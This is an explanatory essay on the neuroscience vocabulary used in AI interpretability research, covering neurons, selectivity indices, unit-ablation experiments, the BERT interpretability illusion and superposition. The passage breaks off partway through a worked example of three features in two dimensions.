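# Neuroscience terms in AI interpretability and the conclusions they support

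## What did interpretability borrow from neuroscience, and how can a word carry a conclusion?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that an automatic training procedure sets. The engineers who train a language model can print out every one of these numbers and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that looks for the internal parts and steps behind a behaviour, therefore work much as observational scientists do. They took much of their vocabulary from neuroscience, including "neuron", "circuit", "selectivity", "lesion" and "attention".

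Those words had settled meanings before anyone applied them to software. A neuroscientist who calls something a neuron already knows it is a cell, with a boundary, a metabolism and a place in a body. None of that is true of a number in a computer's memory, and some conclusions we can safely draw about a cell may not hold for it.

### The brain and the artificial network

A neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses, many of them on its dendrites, the branching fibres that collect input. When the voltage at the base of its output fibre passes a threshold, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, to other neurons. Some synapses make a spike in the receiving neuron more likely, and others make it less likely. The human cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons, according to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical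 pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025).

One classic way to study a neuron is to present many stimuli and record which of them change its firing. A visual neuron's receptive field is the patch of the visual scene where a stimulus affects its firing. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel won a Nobel Prize for work in which they found neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the general method as picking one component and carefully mapping the inputs that drive it. A component's selectivity is how much more it responds to one kind of input than to others.

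The corresponding part of an artificial network is a unit, and a unit is one line of arithmetic. It takes numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and applies a simple function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A common choice for *f* replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The result, *a*, is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, each layer feeds the next, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good.

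Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token as a running state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of this state as a "residual stream", which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, using weights they compute afresh for each input. Ordinary layers of units then work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the state into probabilities for the next token.

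### How the words arrived

The earliest work did not borrow the word "neuron", because it was about real neurons. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) describes nervous activity in the notation of formal logic. Its model neuron either fires or stays silent. It fires if enough of its excitatory synapses were active a moment earlier and no inhibitory synapse was, and the wiring never changes. One of the two had long thought of a neuron's response as equivalent to a proposition about the stimulus that triggers it. On that view, a spike in a cold receptor is equivalent to the statement that something cold is touching the skin. The habit of reading an artificial neuron's activity as a statement about the world therefore dates back to the first artificial neurons.

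McCulloch and Pitts's worked example was an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for an instant but cold if it stays there. They designed a net that reproduces this. Its "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. They added that other assumptions about the receptors would give the same illusion from a different net. They also noted that indefinitely many nets can produce any behaviour their logic can express, so knowing what a system does is not enough to determine its wiring.

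Real neurons change with use and with learning, but McCulloch and Pitts replaced them with fictitious nets of unchanging neurons that would behave in the same way. They warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

Frank Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958) described "a hypothetical nervous system, or machine" with a retina of sensory points, association cells that fire when excitation minus inhibition reaches a threshold, and response cells. Learning changed the strength of a cell's output, which Rosenblatt supposed depended on the cell's metabolism. The article appeared in a psychology journal and dismissed many earlier brain models as "logical contrivances" that failed to match any biological system. Rosenblatt used "cell" and "retina" as part of a theory of the brain that might turn out to be wrong. Engineers later kept the weighted sum and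 the word "neuron" but dropped most of the biology.

The vocabulary of present-day interpretability took shape around an essay by a group then mostly at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed to study an image classifier called InceptionV1 one unit and one weight at a time, an approach they described as "inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology". They put forward three claims:

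- **Features.** "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." A feature corresponds to a direction, which means a weighted combination of the units in a layer. A single unit is the simplest case.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features to form circuits, which are subgraphs of the network. A researcher can study a circuit rigorously and read an algorithm off its weights.
- **Universality.** "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

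Olah and colleagues borrowed the format of their three claims from biology, where Theodor Schwann had made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern cell theory: that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block. His third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues cited this mistake as a reason to state strong claims even when they might prove false. They labelled all three of their own claims speculative and called their evidence for universality anecdotal. Comparisons between models, and between models and brains, have since become a research topic. Four years after Olah and colleagues' paper, He and colleagues listed the same three claims as the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability.

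Interpretability borrowed methods from neuroscience as well as words. InceptionV1 has units that respond to curved boundaries at one orientation, and Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these "curve detectors" really detect curves. Several were standard procedure in visual neuroscience, such as showing the unit artificial curves and plotting its response against their angle, which produces a tuning curve. In the acknowledgements, they thank neuroscientists for "hard-won lessons about methodological weaknesses in our work", and thank one of them, Brian Wandell, for objecting in 2019 that the group was not using tuning curves. Some of what interpretability borrowed was a set of checks, so it would be unfair to treat all the borrowing as a source of error.

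Neuroscience now also borrows from interpretability. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes biological neurons as "polysemantic", the term *Zoom In* used for units that respond to several unrelated things. Ba and collaborators used a method related to the sparse autoencoder, now a popular tool for analyzing language models, to separate the activity of dopamine neurons into one component for the value of a stimulus and another for its salience.

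### What a borrowed word brings along

In *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (2024), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the cognitive neuroscientist Anna Nobre give a general account of how sciences borrow terms. They start from the jurist Carl Schmitt, who argued that modern political concepts such as sovereignty are secularised theological concepts that keep their old structure. Floridi and Nobre think the same happens when a new science grows faster than its vocabulary and takes terms from neighbouring fields. A technical term is tied to a network of other concepts, and it stays tied to them after it is borrowed. Once people speak of machine "learning", for instance, it becomes natural to ask whether machines learn as children do, and to look for similarities that nobody would otherwise have expected. Floridi and Nobre's table of words that AI took from biology and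 psychology includes "neuron", "synapse" and "stimulus".

A companion table lists words that brain science took from computing and information theory, including "circuit", "encoding" and "decoding". So "circuit" had already changed meaning once before interpretability researchers applied it to models.

Floridi and Nobre argue from examples and report no measurement of how often borrowed words mislead specialists. Specialists are unlikely to forget that a unit is a weighted sum. The more plausible danger is that they repeatedly make a small mistake, taking a step that would be reasonable for a brain without noticing that it needs an argument in a model. Interpretability is vulnerable to this because its own definitions are loose, which leaves researchers with the older meanings of the words they borrow. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the field "largely a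 qualitative science" and notes that its researchers share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

Floridi and Nobre think reforming the language is hopeless and also unnecessary, because usage corrects itself as knowledge improves. People still say that the sun rises, though almost nobody believes that it does. James Watt defined horsepower to sell steam engines to people who owned horses, and nobody now takes the word to mean that an engine contains horses. Both examples are fair, but in each case the word became harmless only after the facts were known. Astronomers first had to establish that the earth turns. In interpretability, the corresponding facts, such as whether a given unit has a function of its own, are often what the research is trying to find out, and a loaded word can influence conclusions in the meantime.

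We can test the idea that a word carries a conclusion by separating the term, the assumption that came with it from biology, the conclusion that assumption makes tempting, and a test that could show the conclusion is false for a network. "Neuron" is a good first example.

Interpretability uses the word "neuron" for a unit of a network. Biological neurons are assumed to be natural parts, because a cell membrane marks where each one ends, whether or not anyone is studying it. Calling a unit a neuron makes it tempting to conclude that units are the natural parts of a network, and therefore that a complete list of what each unit responds to would be a dictionary of what the network represents.

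Part of the test is mathematical. Suppose one stage of a network computes *h* = *Ax* from an input *x*, and the next computes *y* = *Bh*, where *A* and *B* are matrices of weights. If we replace *A* with *RA* and *B* with *BR*⁻¹, where *R* is any invertible matrix, such as a rotation, the output is still *y* = *BR*⁻¹*RAx* = *BAx*, but every number in *h* may have changed. The network's behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer the old numbers to the new ones, and a catalogue of what each number "responds to" would describe an arbitrary choice of axes. A purely linear stage has no natural parts in the sense that a brain has cells.

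If the network applies *f* to each middle number separately, so that *y* = *B f*(*Ax*), a rotation no longer cancels out, because *f* acts along particular axes. Interpretability researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis. This gives some reason to treat the layer's units as real parts, but the mathematics doesn't determine how strong that reason is.

The rest of the test is empirical, and the results in *Zoom In* are mixed. The curve detectors did well on all seven arguments. But another InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these had some subtle property in common and concluded that they did not. They also found a car detector whose signal the next layer spreads over several units that mostly detect dogs. A dictionary with one entry per unit would work for the curve detectors but fail for the units that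 mix cars with cats or dogs. The essay's definition of a feature as a direction allows for this, although Olah and colleagues often find it most helpful to talk about individual neurons.

So the conclusion that the word "neuron" suggests is false for some parts of a network, true for some units, and still needs checking for the rest. Checking case by case is more useful than objecting to metaphors in general, and the conclusions suggested by "circuit", "lesion" and "attention" should be checked the same way.

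### An open machine and a closed cell

How far a neuroscientist's caution should carry over depends on how alike the two objects are. They differ enormously in what an experimenter can get at. Olah (2021), in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, an informal note, listed the advantages of working on networks:

- A researcher can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, with no recording noise, and come back later to find the units unchanged.
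- The weights are there to read. Neuroscientists labour to map which neurons connect to which, and a finished map would still leave out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits.
- Image networks reuse the same weights across the picture. By Olah's count the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct units, against some 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex.
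- Starting from random noise, a researcher can adjust an image step by step until it drives a unit as hard as possible. This is feature visualisation.
- Switching units off, forcing them on or rewriting single weights is easy.
- Everyone can study the same network. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, and colleagues elsewhere never had any.

Olah added, as a bonus, relief from the moral cost of animal experiments.

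The count of 1,000 units comes from a small image network, whereas the largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights. Access depends on who holds the weights, and a model that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface may be nearly as hard for them to inspect as a brain. Feature visualisation has held up less well than the rest. Olah's argument for it was causal: whatever appears in the finished image is there because it made the unit fire more. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments in which such methods produced compelling pictures with only a weak tie to the computation they were meant to explain. The paper also observes that vision researchers working on networks went through much the same history as neuroscientists, beginning with single selective units and later doubting what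 selectivity explains. They did so despite having perfect recordings. Better access removes doubt about what the units did on a given input, but researchers still have to infer what follows from it.

The other main difference is the cell itself. Neuroscientists call the textbook unit a "point neuron" because it sums all its inputs at a single point. Real dendrites do more than pass signals along. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) reviews evidence that stretches of dendrite produce local spikes. One kind of spike requires two conditions at once, so it acts roughly like a logical AND. Human cortical dendrites can also compute "exclusive or" (one input or the other, but not both) within a single branch. A single point neuron cannot do that, and an artificial network normally needs an extra layer for it.

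In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the spikes of a detailed computer simulation of one large neuron from the cortex. A network needed five to eight layers to do it. When they removed the type of receptor that produces the AND-like dendritic spikes, a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty seems to come from the dendrites. ELSC, the Hebrew University's brain sciences centre, estimates in *In the Spotlight* that simulating the one cell takes roughly 600 to 900 point neurons. Shapira and colleagues report that simulated human neurons are harder to imitate than simulated rat neurons at every network depth they tried.

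These figures measure how hard it is to copy a simulation. They do not show that a living brain uses all that complexity, a question the Hebrew University's summary leaves to future work. Still, they make "neuron" seem an odd name for a unit. If one simulated cell takes several hundred units to copy, the closest biological counterpart of a unit may be a small stretch of dendrite. The formula for a unit is also completely known, and the open question is what role its activation plays in the network. For a neuron, how it turns inputs into spikes is still a research problem.

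One difference may make networks harder to study than brains. He and colleagues raise the possibility that, if learning in the brain relies on local signals, brains could end up more modular than networks, whose training adjusts all the weights together. Functions would then be harder to locate in a network than in a brain. If so, a researcher who expects to find a "language area" in a model is relying on a property that brains have and models may lack.

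### The network as a compiled program

Olah has also proposed an analogy from software rather than biology. Programmers write software in a readable language, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions, without the names and comments that made it intelligible. Reverse engineers work backwards from those instructions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares a network's weights to the compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs it, its activations to the contents of memory, and a unit or feature direction to a variable.

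Someone who starts from this picture will reach different conclusions, first about how to study a network. A neuroscientist presents stimuli and records responses. Olah points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input size, so no amount of sampling can cover them. A reverse engineer can instead read the code, which is finite however many inputs there are. By analogy, a researcher studying a network would read the weights and use recordings to help interpret them.

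The analogy also changes what counts as the meaning of a part. Hubel and Wiesel characterised a neuron by what makes it fire, but a variable in a program gets its meaning from what later operations do with it. A researcher who thinks of a unit as a variable will look at how later parts of the network use it, as well as which images excite it, before deciding what it represents.

Neuroscientists and reverse engineers disagree most sharply about units that respond to both cats and cars. Neuroscientists call this pattern mixed selectivity, in which one neuron responds to a combination of several task variables. In theoretical work described by He and colleagues, it is an advantage because a population of such neurons can support many different readings of the same activity. To a reverse engineer, it is a sign of having divided the memory in the wrong places, and Olah suggests that finding the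 right divisions is arguably the central task of the field. Researchers can therefore use the same recording to support a theory of why mixed units are useful or a programme to get rid of them, depending on which analogy they have in mind.

The program analogy also assumes that a neural network has variables to recover. A reverse engineer can be confident that a compiled program had variables because somebody wrote them, but nobody wrote variables into a neural network. In his note, Olah explicitly assumes "for a moment" that a network's activity can be understood in terms of independent, interpretable features, and he says that "feature" is surprisingly hard to define. If the assumption is wrong, a researcher could keep dividing the network's activity into neat pieces indefinitely, and give each one a sensible name, without finding anything that the network computes with.

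## If a unit responds to one thing, is that what the unit is for?

A neuroscientist who finds that a neuron fires most for vertical edges has described its tuning. It is natural to infer that the neuron's function is to detect vertical edges. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes the search for a neuron's preferred stimulus as the canonical method for analysing single neurons, and reports that it has become canonical for artificial units too. Interpretability researchers adopted the inference from tuning to function along with the method.

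Recording what a unit responds to is not enough to show what it is for. A smoke alarm in a student kitchen may go off almost only for toast, but it is still there to detect fires. To infer a neuron's purpose from its responses, a researcher has to assume that the stimuli were a fair sample of what the neuron normally encounters, and that other neurons use its signal for that purpose. As with neurons, no engineer chose a purpose for the units of a trained network, so what a unit is for can only mean its contribution to what the network does. An experimenter can try to measure that contribution by removing the unit.

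### Grandmother cells

Researchers can record single neurons in people only when a patient needs brain electrodes for medical reasons. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how this works in epilepsy patients whose seizures do not respond to drugs. Surgeons implant probes to find where the seizures start. Wires 0.04 mm wide extend from the probe tips and record neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. The patient looks at about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and relatives, six times each, and the researchers later retest the neurons that responded.

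One neuron, retested with 12 pictures, fired 45% of its spikes during showings of Stonehenge. A neuron with no preference would have fired about 8% of its spikes then. The best-known neuron of this kind responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Some of these "concept cells" also fire for a person's written or spoken name.

Horace Barlow had proposed a similar idea in 1972, a "neuron doctrine" for the psychology of perception. As *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* quotes it, the doctrine was that perceptions come from the activity of "a rather small number of neurons" in a large and mostly silent population. Each neuron had a "trigger feature", a pattern that made it fire even when other conditions varied.

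By then the extreme version of this idea had a mocking name, the "grandmother cell". Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name to a lecture that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin gave at MIT in 1969. Lettvin told students about a fictional Russian surgeon who removes all the cells that encode a patient's mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost every association with his own. The surgeon then moves on to "grandmother cells". At about the same time, Jerzy Konorski in Poland had seriously proposed "gnostic units" for complex objects. Hubel and Wiesel doubted that a cell for one's grandmother existed, but added that "we have no good alternative to offer".

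The debate was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed on what a grandmother cell was. Barwich points out that the term could mean a cell for one's own grandmother or for any grandmother, and that it was unclear whether her voice or the smell of her house should activate it. A strict definition by Bowers, quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, requires that the neuron code for one familiar thing and contribute directly to the representation of nothing else. Testing a neuron with a hundred pictures can hardly establish the second requirement. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, and did not respond to a picture of Aniston next to Brad Pitt. Without the pictures of Kudrow and Pitt, it would have looked like a perfect Aniston detector.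 Barwich considers the grandmother cell a failed idea because it blurred the differences between several explanations of selective firing, though she thinks the failure was useful. Roy (2020), in a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, disputes that it failed.

Barrett and colleagues note that neuroscientists concentrated on neurons with clear tuning partly because of the technical limits on recording. Later studies found that such neurons are relatively uncommon and that neurons with ambiguous tuning carry a good deal of information about the task. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read task variables from the population after leaving out the individually selective neurons. These findings made it important to know how much the selective neurons matter. Silencing a single neuron in a living brain and measuring what the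 animal loses is very difficult, but silencing a unit in an artificial network takes one line of code.

### A number for selectivity

To compare tuning with function across hundreds of units, a researcher has to turn tuning into a number. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from studies of the visual cortex:

*s* = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

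Here *m* is the unit's average activation for the class of images that activates it most, and *r* is its average activation over all the other classes. Suppose a network sorts pictures into four classes, and one unit averages 6 for dogs, 2 for cats, 1 for cars and 0 for ships. Then *m* is 6, *r* is (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1, and the unit's selectivity is (6 − 1)/(6 + 1) = 5/7, or about 0.71. Selectivity ranges from 0, for a unit with the same average activation for every class, to 1, for a unit that is active for only one class.

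It is easy to read too much into the index. When there are many classes, a unit can score close to 1 while responding strongly to several of them. A unit that responds equally to ten classes out of 1,000, and to nothing else, scores 0.98. Whether a score counts as selective also depends on the other units it is compared with. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) reports median scores of 0.90 and 0.91 in two upper layers of AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Its example of a non-selective unit scored 0.71, the same as the dog unit above. The index also ignores how strong the response is. If we divide the dog unit's four averages by 100, it still scores 0.71, although the next layer now receives a hundredth of the signal.

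### Removing the selective units

Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether selective units matter more to a network's performance. In three image classifiers of increasing size, they ablated one unit at a time by fixing its activation at zero, then measured how much performance fell. In the smallest network, which reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the less selective units tended to do more harm.

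Part of that negative correlation may come from pooling the layers. In these networks, selectivity rises with depth and the damage from ablation falls, which would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later ones showed none. Even so, high selectivity did not identify the important units in any layer. They concluded that studying networks through their most selective units "may be misleading". They also said, though later summaries tend to omit it, that they had measured selectivity for whole classes, such as "dog", and had not tested it for features such as curves or fur.

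Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They repeated the ablations on networks including a version of AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered that network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10% when removed.

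Whatever the experimenter removes, some of the 365 classes will be affected more than others. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by also removing random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of units. This did less damage to the worst-hit classes than removing individual units did, so the damage from removing units was not just a result of picking the worst of 365 classes.

Zhou and colleagues called selectivity a reasonably good predictor of a unit's importance to particular classes. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, put the correlation between selectivity and the largest single-class drop at about −0.22 and called it relatively weak. (The correlation is negative because Zhou and colleagues recorded drops as negative numbers, so removing more selective units tended to do more damage.) At that strength, selectivity accounts for about 5% of the variation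 in damage between units. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many made little difference to any.

Zhou and colleagues' own prediction test supports the same conclusion. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks, then used it to predict, for each unit of two other networks, which class would suffer most from the unit's removal. Given the unit's selectivity for every class, the classifier was right 38% of the time. Random guessing among 365 place classes would almost never succeed, so tuning does carry information about function, although the predictions were wrong more often than right.

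Kanda and colleagues found a reason why selective units can look useless or even harmful. In one layer of AlexNet, they identified 597 units that were more selective than the median and whose removal slightly improved the network. Removing one of these units typically made the network worse on the category the unit responded to most and better on the rest. The effects were tiny, and they used only images that the networks already handled well, but they found the same pattern in a second network. When they deleted many units at once, the networks that kept a mixture of selective and non-selective units did best.

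Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training instead of the trained network. Where training normally minimises a measure of error, they had it minimise

error − *α* × *S*

where *S* is the average selectivity of the network's units and *α* is a number that the experimenter sets. A positive *α* favours selective units and a negative one discourages them. In one network they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, with a loss of about 2%. In another, reducing selectivity *raised* accuracy by more than 2%. Pushing selectivity up, even a little, made every network worse. They also checked whether the selectivity had merely moved from single units into mixtures of units, and found that it had fallen there too.

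The best evidence on the other side came later in 2020, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. Bau, Zhu and colleagues compared the places where a unit is most active in an image with the outlines of 1,825 kinds of object, part, material and colour. In a network trained only to name types of scene, one unit picked out aeroplanes, although they were never a label in its training.

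Bau and colleagues then ablated units and measured the effect on single classes. The four units that mattered most for telling ski resorts from other places responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four, out of 512 in the layer, cut accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top twenty cut it to 53.5% (guessing gives 50%) but barely changed accuracy over all classes. Removing the other 492 instead left accuracy on ski resorts at 77.7%.

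They also worked on an image generator that draws churches. Removing 20 tree units took away more than half of the tree pixels and revealed the parts of the buildings behind the trees. Switching on 20 door units added a door to a wall or in place of a window, but not in the sky. These units help to draw trees and doors. It would be wrong to call them detectors, because they are active before there is a picture to detect anything in.

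### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from averaging. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points, which is easy to overlook. Zhou and colleagues were right that their results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. Per-class accuracy is also a fairer test of the claim people usually want to make. Someone who thinks a unit is for recognising beds would expect removing it to lower accuracy on bedrooms, but has no reason to expect the same for waterfalls.

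Removing one unit at a time can also miss a function that several units share. In the ski-resort experiment, accuracy kept falling as Bau and colleagues removed more of the relevant units. Amjad and colleagues, cited by Leavitt and Morcos, confirmed the original result for single ablations, but when they removed units cumulatively, selectivity seemed to help.

If a network trained to have almost no selective units classifies nearly as well as an ordinary one, the task does not require such units. An ordinary network may still use the ones it has. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* is a fair title as a comment on how networks might be trained, but the training experiment doesn't settle whether an ordinary network uses its bed unit.

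Bau and colleagues found the four units whose removal most hurt recognition of ski resorts, then looked at what those units respond to. The units had sensible tuning, but this does not show how often a unit with sensible tuning is important, and the weak correlation of 0.22 suggests that it often is not. Units important to many classes did match recognisable concepts more closely than units important to one class or none, so the relationship is not limited to ski resorts.

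Even in this favourable case, the unit responds to snow, but the network uses it to recognise ski resorts. A researcher who finds a bed unit has good reason to check first whether the network uses it to recognise bedrooms, but should expect that many such checks will find it does not.

### One unit with several meanings

The discussion so far has taken the tuning as given. But a unit's apparent meaning depends on what the experimenter chose to show it, as the Aniston neuron suggests and experiments on language models have clearly shown.

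In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran more than 600,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early transformer, and read the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given unit. For unit 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were about the meaning of song titles. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages were about events and began with a date. In those from novels, people took things out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher who had used only Quora could reasonably have concluded that the unit was for song titles.

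Other units showed this too. Two annotators agreed that the top sentences shared a pattern for 80% of the units they examined, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of ten sentences. Each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The annotators also agreed on a pattern for 82% of random directions, about the same rate as for units.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to several causes. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, distinct enough that a simple classifier can identify a sentence's collection from its activations. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common, whether or not the direction is meaningful. The annotators' eagerness to find patterns also contributes. The most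 generous annotator reported nearly three times as many patterns per direction as the strictest.

Some directions did keep a meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether the frequency of a given common word rose or fell steadily along a given unit's axis. It did in roughly a quarter of cases in any single collection and in 1.9% of cases in all four at once, which is still far above chance. Most of the apparent meaning found in one collection was specific to that collection.

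Units probably do differ from random directions in some networks. The 768 numbers that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined are BERT's running state, which does not pass through a function such as *f* one unit at a time, so there was little reason to expect those numbers to be natural parts. There is more reason to expect this of units in image networks, and there Zhou and colleagues found that units did differ from random directions. But the problem of the narrow dataset can arise for any unit in any network. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, which would have exposed the problem with the song-title unit in an afternoon.

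### Single units in language models

Claims about single units in language models can be tested with the same two checks, changing the dataset and removing the unit. In the best-known example, Radford and colleagues reported in 2017 that a "sentiment neuron" in a network trained to predict text tracked whether a passage was positive or negative. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a later experiment in which Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit and found that the network could label sentiment almost as well without it. The network therefore did not depend on the unit for that task, even though the unit responded to sentiment. By contrast, Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic properties did more damage than removing less selective ones.

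*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies "next-token neurons", units that it associates with predicting one specific next token. This claim is more promising because it covers the unit's effect on the output as well as what activates it. The paper suggests that the BERT illusion may not apply because such units should behave consistently in any context, and because the test sentences for each unit came from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. Two parts is a weak requirement, since it took several collections to show how unstable unit 221 was, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur. In its ablation experiment, removing the attention heads linked to these units lowered the probability of the expected token more when the head had been active than when it had not. This is good evidence about the heads but only indirect evidence about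 the units.

More recent work defines "unit" more broadly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a unit as a part of a network "that can have an independent meaning", and counts any single number that a network computes from its input, including mixtures of neurons and the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. This definition may well pick out better candidates, but knowing what a unit responds to is still not enough to establish what it is for. Hu and colleagues (2026) continue to treat selectivity and causal contribution as separate questions, and cite new work by Dipani and Ratan Murty that again found selectivity to be a poor guide to importance.

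Leavitt and Morcos give examples of testable claims. If a network needs single units selective for curves to be accurate, then removing one should hurt its performance on round objects, and removing a more selective unit should hurt it more. If the network relies more on curve directions spread across many units, then removing one of those directions should do more damage than removing any single unit. Experiments could show either prediction to be false, unlike a gallery of the ten images that activate a unit most strongly.

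## Is a feature a real part of the network or a product of the method?

If single units are poor guides to what a network does, researchers can study features instead, which Olah and colleagues defined as directions in a layer's activations. A direction can involve every unit in the layer, so a feature can exist even where no unit has a clear meaning. But directions are harder to find than units, which are explicit in the code. A layer has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a method to pick some out, and every such method relies on assumptions about what features are like.

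Researchers use the word "feature" both for a property that the network represents and for each direction that their software reports, which makes it easy to forget that the two may not match. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, distinguish them by calling the software's output "latents", which are entries in a learned dictionary. Experiments are then needed to determine whether a latent corresponds to anything in the network.

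### From the frog's eye to the population

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts recorded from fibres of the frog's optic nerve and sorted them by what made them fire. One kind fired when a small dark object moved into view, and kept firing if the object stopped there. The paper suggests that these fibres act as a system for detecting a bug within reach. Neuroscientists came to call such cells feature detectors, where the feature was something in the world, such as a bug. Interpretability researchers later used "feature" for something inside the network, so nobody can confirm that a feature exists by looking at the outside world.

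Feature detectors could not explain everything neuroscientists recorded. In 1986 Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner studied neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys reaching in different directions. Each neuron fired most for one direction and less as the reach turned away from it, so no single neuron could specify the movement. But when the researchers added the neurons' preferred directions, weighting each by how much the neuron fired, the sum pointed close to the direction the arm moved.

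Rigotti and colleagues (2013) ran the prefrontal experiment in which task variables stayed readable without the individually selective neurons. Their monkeys saw two pictures in a row and then had to either recognise or recall the sequence. Many neurons showed mixed selectivity, responding to combinations such as a particular picture in a particular task.

Mixed neurons make some computations possible that pure ones do not. Suppose neuron *A* fires when the task is recall, neuron *B* fires when the first picture is a flower, and a downstream cell should fire when exactly one of these is true. Whatever the weights *a* and *b* on the two neurons, the cell's input is *a* or *b* in the two cases where it should fire, and 0 or *a* + *b* in the two where it should stay silent. Both pairs have the same total, so no threshold can separate them. If we add a mixed neuron *C* that fires only when both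 conditions hold, the sum *A* + *B* − 2*C* gives the right answer every time. Rigotti and colleagues found that mixed activity spread over many dimensions when the monkeys performed correctly, and over fewer when they made errors.

Interpretability researchers moved away from studying single units for reasons similar to neuroscientists'. They found that some units seemed to have several meanings, and that a network could do without some selective units. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists first asked what a neuron responds to, then what many neurons carry together, and then how that joint activity changes over time. Interpretability researchers mostly kept the idea of a detector for each thing, but looked for the detectors among directions instead of single units.

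### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with 1,000 units can have at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the proposal that networks represent more features than they have units by using directions that are not all perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks with features they had chosen in advance. The smallest interesting case has three features and two units.

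Space the three directions evenly, at 120 degrees to each other:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
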